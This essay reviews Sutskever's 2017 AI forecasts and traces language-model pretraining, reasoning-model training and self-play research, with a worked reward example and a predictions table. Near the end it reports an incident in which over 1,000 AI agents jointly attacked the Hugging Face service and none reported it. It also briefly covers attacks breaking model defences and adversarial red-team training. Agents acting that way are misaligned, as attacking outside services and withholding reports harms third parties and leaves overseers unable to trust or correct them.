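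The third promise, on 12 July, was to "completely solve" adversarial examples by the end of August. These are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network. The problem is still open. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time.

The prediction about chatbots came closest of the three-year predictions. In January 2020 Google reported that human judges found 79% of the replies from its chatbot Meena sensible and specific, compared with 86% for people. Google did not release Meena, and the public had to wait for ChatGPT in November 2022. Sutskever was right that no chatbot would pass the Turing test by 2020. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

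Programming contests took much longer. In July 2025 a human programmer still beat OpenAI's entry at the AtCoder World Tour Finals. That September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved all 12 problems from the ICPC World Finals, the main university contest, where the best human team solved 11. By October 2026, OpenAI had then released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science since 2002, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Robotics is not completely solved. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it could not yet do alone.

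The hardware forecast was far too high for individual chips. By Nvidia's figures, the speed of its leading chip in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use rose roughly eightfold in five years, from about 125 trillion operations a second for the V100 in 2017 to about 990 trillion for the H100 in 2022. Laboratories made up part of the difference by buying many more chips, and the $10 billion estimate now looks low. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. But much of that hardware will serve users, and nobody yet knows what AGI requires, so the estimate can't yet be judged.

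| Prediction | Promised date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-against-one Dota solved | 12 July 2017 | 11 August 2017 | OpenAI |
| Adversarial examples completely solved | End of August 2017 | Not yet | Nasr and colleagues |
| One of three robot-hand feats | 12 December 2017 | October 2019 | OpenAI, Rubik's cube paper |
| Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | Not yet | 1X |
| Long-standing theorem proved by AI | July 2020 | October 2026 at the latest | Aaronson |
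| Programming contests won consistently | July 2020 | First result above every human team at the ICPC finals: September 2025 | OpenAI, ICPC announcement |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Between January 2020 and November 2022 | Google; release of ChatGPT |
| No chatbot passes the Turing test | Up to July 2020 | Correct | Jones and Bergen |
| Hardware ten times faster every year | 2021 to 2022 | About eight times faster in five years, per chip | Nvidia |
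| Enough computing power for a chance of AGI | July 2021 at the earliest | Unknown, as it depends on the algorithm | – |
| The right algorithm, and so AGI | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 at the earliest | Not by mid-2025 | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| AGI with under $10 billion of hardware | None | Open | Stargate announcement |

The predictions that clearly came true late took about two to five times as long as Sutskever had allowed. Dota took two months instead of one, the robot hand took 28 months instead of six, and the contests and the theorem took eight or nine years instead of three. The two problems he expected to be "completely" solved are both still open, so his strongly worded predictions were not more reliable.

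Sutskever's own later comments help in judging his dates for AGI. In November 2025, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That weakness is close to two of the missing ideas on his 2017 list: using knowledge of one thing to learn another, and adapting to unfamiliar situations. The models he was describing had learned first from human text, rather than in the competitive simulation where he had expected researchers to find the algorithm.

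## The route through language models and reasoning models

A listener at Sutskever's MIT lecture called the state of generative language modelling "pretty abysmal" and asked what would improve it. Sutskever agreed that it was far from great, but said that just scaling up existing models would go "surprisingly far". He mainly meant making them deeper, and guessed that a model with a thousand layers would be "pretty amazing" once the hardware could run it. He also objected to training a model and then freezing it, because he thought the general ability lay in the training. He said that more training and inference at test time, while the model works on a problem, would be "another important boost".

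Sutskever gave this answer in passing after a lecture on other topics, and it describes the next eight years of AI better than the lecture did.

### What human text supplied

OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, four months after the lecture, with Sutskever among the authors. Its training began with pretraining, in which a network reads text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining minimizes

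−Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t. Each update makes the token that a person actually wrote more likely. Reinforcement learning also adjusts log-probabilities, but those of the agent's own actions, and in proportion to the reward. Sutskever had made this comparison at MIT: in ordinary supervised learning the data contains the desired answer, while in reinforcement learning the agent's own randomness becomes the target if the result is good. An agent that starts from nothing must therefore stumble on good behaviour before it can learn it, which is why the wrestlers needed a hand-made reward for standing up. A language model has billions of examples from the start.

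The first GPT had 117 million parameters and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. The researchers then trained it separately on 12 language tasks, and it beat the best earlier systems on 9 of them. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages. It could attempt some tasks, such as summarizing an article, without further training. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens of text. It had only 96 layers, so Sutskever was right about scale but wrong about depth. He had also said that larger datasets might not be needed, but GPT-3 trained on hundreds of times as much text as the first GPT's books contained.

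GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, as Sutskever had wanted from meta-learning. Its parameters didn't change in the process. The GPT-3 paper described this as meta-learning. The model got 34% of three-digit additions right with no examples and 80% with 50 examples. Nobody had to assemble the training tasks, because ordinary text is full of lists, translations, and questions followed by answers.

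Sutskever had said that new tasks must resemble the training tasks, and that limitation still applied. GPT-3 got only 9% of five-digit additions right, even with examples in its prompt. But the training data now covered most of what people write about, so many more new tasks resembled something in it.

Pretraining dealt with a problem that self-play had left open. The opponent in self-play determines how hard the tasks are but not what they are about, so playing Dota does not teach an agent to fill in a tax form. In November 2025, Sutskever told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the two main strengths of pretraining are that there is a great deal of data and that nobody has to think hard about which data to use. He described the data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". A person can also give a language model a new task by typing it in, which the Dota bot's trainers could not do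 with their bot.

The supply of text is finite, and text mostly shows a language model what people have already done. Both limits gave laboratories a reason to return to reinforcement learning.

### How reasoning models learn

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. It writes out a long chain of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Sutskever had recommended the latter, inference at test time. His other suggestion, training at test time, has spread more slowly, though Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used it at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, continuing to train on variations of each problem during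 the contest.

OpenAI did not publish o1's training algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek did publish one for its model R1 in January 2025, and an experimental version called R1-Zero shows the method most clearly, because it went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, each with its own reasoning. A program then compares the final result with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. This automatic check is a verifiable reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then calculates how far each answer i is above or below the average of its group:

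A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for answer i. The update makes every token of an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on the size of the change, as in PPO.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The model therefore becomes more likely to reason as it did in the two successful attempts. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, no answer differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that question, for the same reason that an agent learns nothing from a hopelessly one-sided match. The group mean serves as the expected reward b in the policy gradient rule.

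R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its work, although DeepSeek had shown it no examples of this. The finished R1 had more human help: DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of worked examples because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

This way of learning wastes a lot of information. Sutskever pointed out on the podcast that the model learns nothing until it has proposed a complete solution, even if it spent thousands of steps on a hopeless approach. He expects value functions, which estimate partway through how well an attempt is going, to make training more efficient. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was harsher in his own interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He called this kind of training "sucking supervision through a straw" and said that the update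 rewards every step that led to a correct answer, including any wrong turns.

Even so, the method turns computing power into training data, which is what Sutskever most wanted from self-play. More computing power lets the model make more attempts at a fixed set of questions, and the model then trains on the successful ones. But unlike self-play, the method has no opponent. A mathematics problem does not get harder as the model improves, so people have to keep finding suitable problems. Sutskever said he had heard that every company has teams that produce new training environments, and he suspected that they take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on.

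Reasoning models also depend on their pretraining. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped create o1, argued in *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, that the same method would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, just as a pigeon won't play good chess however long it thinks. This fits how the group average works, since a model that never finds a correct answer gets no training signal. R1-Zero is also less like AlphaGo Zero than its name suggests, because it started from a network pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random moves.

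Brown also recalled a conversation with Sutskever from before these models existed. Both thought pretraining alone would become too expensive before it reached superintelligence. Brown expected that finding the missing method would take a long time, while Sutskever thought it might not be that hard.

### Self-play with language models

The original AlphaGo learned from human games, searched for good moves, and then improved by playing itself. Language models have gone through close equivalents of the first two stages. Brown told Latent Space that this comparison is misleading, although it leads many people to expect self-play next. Self-play is guaranteed to converge only in two-player games where one side wins what the other loses. Mathematics has no opponent to guard against, and nobody wants a purely defensive strategy there. According to *Multi-Agent AI* (2025), a set of notes on his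 Berkeley lecture that October, Brown said that people's intuitions about self-play are overfit to Go and chess.

If one copy of a model sets problems for another and wins whenever the other fails, its best strategy is to pose problems that are impossible or absurdly long. *Absolute Zero*, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, avoids this with a different reward. One model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. The tasks are to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. If the solver succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the proposer receives 1 − p, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. A task solved once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. This reward favors tasks that are hard for the solver but still possible.

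Zhao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model pretrained largely on code. They trained it further without any human-written problems, and its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics. The rise in mathematics is more interesting because this further training used only programming tasks. Larger models improved more than this one.

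*SPIRAL*, published by Bo Liu and colleagues in June 2025, is closer to what Sutskever described in 2017. A language model played simple games against itself, including noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. After training on Kuhn poker alone, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 8.6 points higher on mathematics tests and 8.4 points higher on general reasoning. It did better than a copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by an expert system. The hide-and-seek agents could not reuse their shelter-building in a related task, so a gain that carries over from poker to mathematics looks like a large advance.

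Part of the gain may have little to do with poker. In *Spurious Rewards*, also from June 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families, such as Llama, gained little or nothing from random rewards. Qwen models probably have useful habits from pretraining that almost any reinforcement learning brings out. Absolute Zero raised a Llama model's overall score by only about 3 points, compared with 10 for the Qwen model of similar size. Self-play probably contributed something in both experiments, but the language model's earlier training seems to matter a great deal.

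It is also unclear how long such gains can continue. *R-Zero*, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues in August 2025, rewarded one model for setting questions that another would answer consistently about half the time, similar to the even match that Sutskever prized. No program checked the answers, so the majority answer counted as correct. As the questions got harder, the accuracy of those majority answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, so the solver was increasingly trained on its own wrong answers. *SPICE*, by Liu and colleagues in October 2025, addressed this kind of problem by letting the question-setter draw on documents that the solver could not see. That worked better than self-play without documents, but it again relies on the human text that self-play was supposed to replace.

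Self-play has a more natural use where there is a real adversary. In her talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Natasha Jaques (2025), who co-wrote SPIRAL, described a method in which one model learned to write prompts that provoke harmful outputs while another learned to respond safely. She reported that it reduced harmful outputs by 95% and increased refusals by only 5%. An attacker trained by itself tends to repeat the same few attacks, whereas one that faces an improving defender has to find new ones. In theory, the defender can respond safely to any prompt once the two models reach a Nash equilibrium, but it is hard to show that large networks have reached one.

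### Sutskever's own review, and two others

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Patel asked Sutskever why nobody had publicly shown self-play working with language models. Patel overlooked the experiments from earlier that year, but Sutskever did not dispute the premise. He said self-play had interested him because it offered a way to create models from computing power alone, which matters a great deal if data is the ultimate bottleneck. But he considered its old form, in which agents compete against each other, "too narrow" because it was good only for negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills.

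Much the same skills had featured in the society of agents that he thought could produce general intelligence, but by 2025 he regarded them as a specialty. He did not say what had changed his mind. By then, pretrained models could already negotiate, write software and prove theorems without being trained through competition.

He added that self-play had "found a home" in related methods. In debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. In prover-verifier training, one model writes a solution and another looks for errors. Laboratories also use language models as judges that have an incentive to find mistakes. DeepSeekMath-V2, released the same month as the interview, used a verifier to score a generator's proofs. As the generator improved, its harder proofs became new training material for the verifier. This was a true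 arms race, but people started it by supplying contest problems and expert grades for early proofs. The model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics contest.

Sutskever also suggested using competition to make models more varied. Pretrained models are very similar, he said, because they learn from the same data. If several agents can see one another's work on a problem, each has a reason to try a different approach. In 2017, he had instead valued opponents for being equally strong.

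Karpathy was more critical of games. He left OpenAI in June 2017, the month of Sutskever's email, and told Patel eight years later that the field's emphasis on game-playing had been a misstep, including at OpenAI. He had wanted agents that could do office work, and had worked on Universe, a project in which agents operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed too, because the agents got rewards so rarely that they learned almost nothing. He concluded that they had needed a language model's knowledge first, and today's computer-using agents are built in that order, starting with a language model. He objected to the sequence but called self-play itself extremely powerful. He expected to see a version for language models in which one model invents problems for another to solve, though he thought no one had really done it yet.

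Brown makes the best case for putting many agents together. He told Latent Space that people in the Stone Age had the same brains as people today but could not build a nuclear reactor. The difference came from billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years, and he thinks AI systems could build up a civilization in a similar way. His idea resembles Sutskever's society of agents, but it relies much more on accumulated knowledge than on rivalry.

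In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, using 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Brown told Patel (2026), in *Agent swarms, alignment, & recursive self-improvement*, that the agents are mainly a way to do more thinking in parallel, since nobody wants to wait three years for one agent to finish. On some benchmarks, four agents take half as long as one and cost twice as much. He gave the multi-agent system less than a tenth of the credit for the proof and the underlying model most of the rest, according to the Chinese version of the interview by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品*. His estimate is a judgement, because OpenAI had not tested how long a single agent would need.

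These agents can send each other messages at any time, and with little other structure they developed a hierarchy that included something like middle managers. Unlike the agents in Sutskever's imagined society, they did not have to invent language or institutions. Brown said they knew about organizations from human text, and that OpenAI had suggested sensible ways to communicate and deliberately trained them to cooperate.

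Sutskever had also warned at MIT that a society of agents would pose an alignment problem. Patel asked Brown about an incident in which more than 1,000 agents jointly attacked an outside service, Hugging Face, and none of them reported it. Brown blamed the underlying model's misaligned goals rather than the number of agents. He pointed out that training had not rewarded them for reporting the others.

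### What Safe Superintelligence has shown

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), whose only planned product is a safe superintelligent system. SSI has raised $7 billion and employs more than 50 people in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). In July 2026 it gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

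SSI had published no research by late August 2026, as 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) noted, and had no product. Gavin Baker, one of its investors, had said that its first model would come out around the end of that month. No release appears to have been reported by early December. Articles about the expected model describe its methods only from rumour, so they don't establish whether SSI uses self-play.

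Sutskever has said little about SSI's work except that it has a different technical approach and is investigating ideas about why people generalize so much better than models. In November 2025, he expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. In July 2017, he had forecast AGI in six to eight years.
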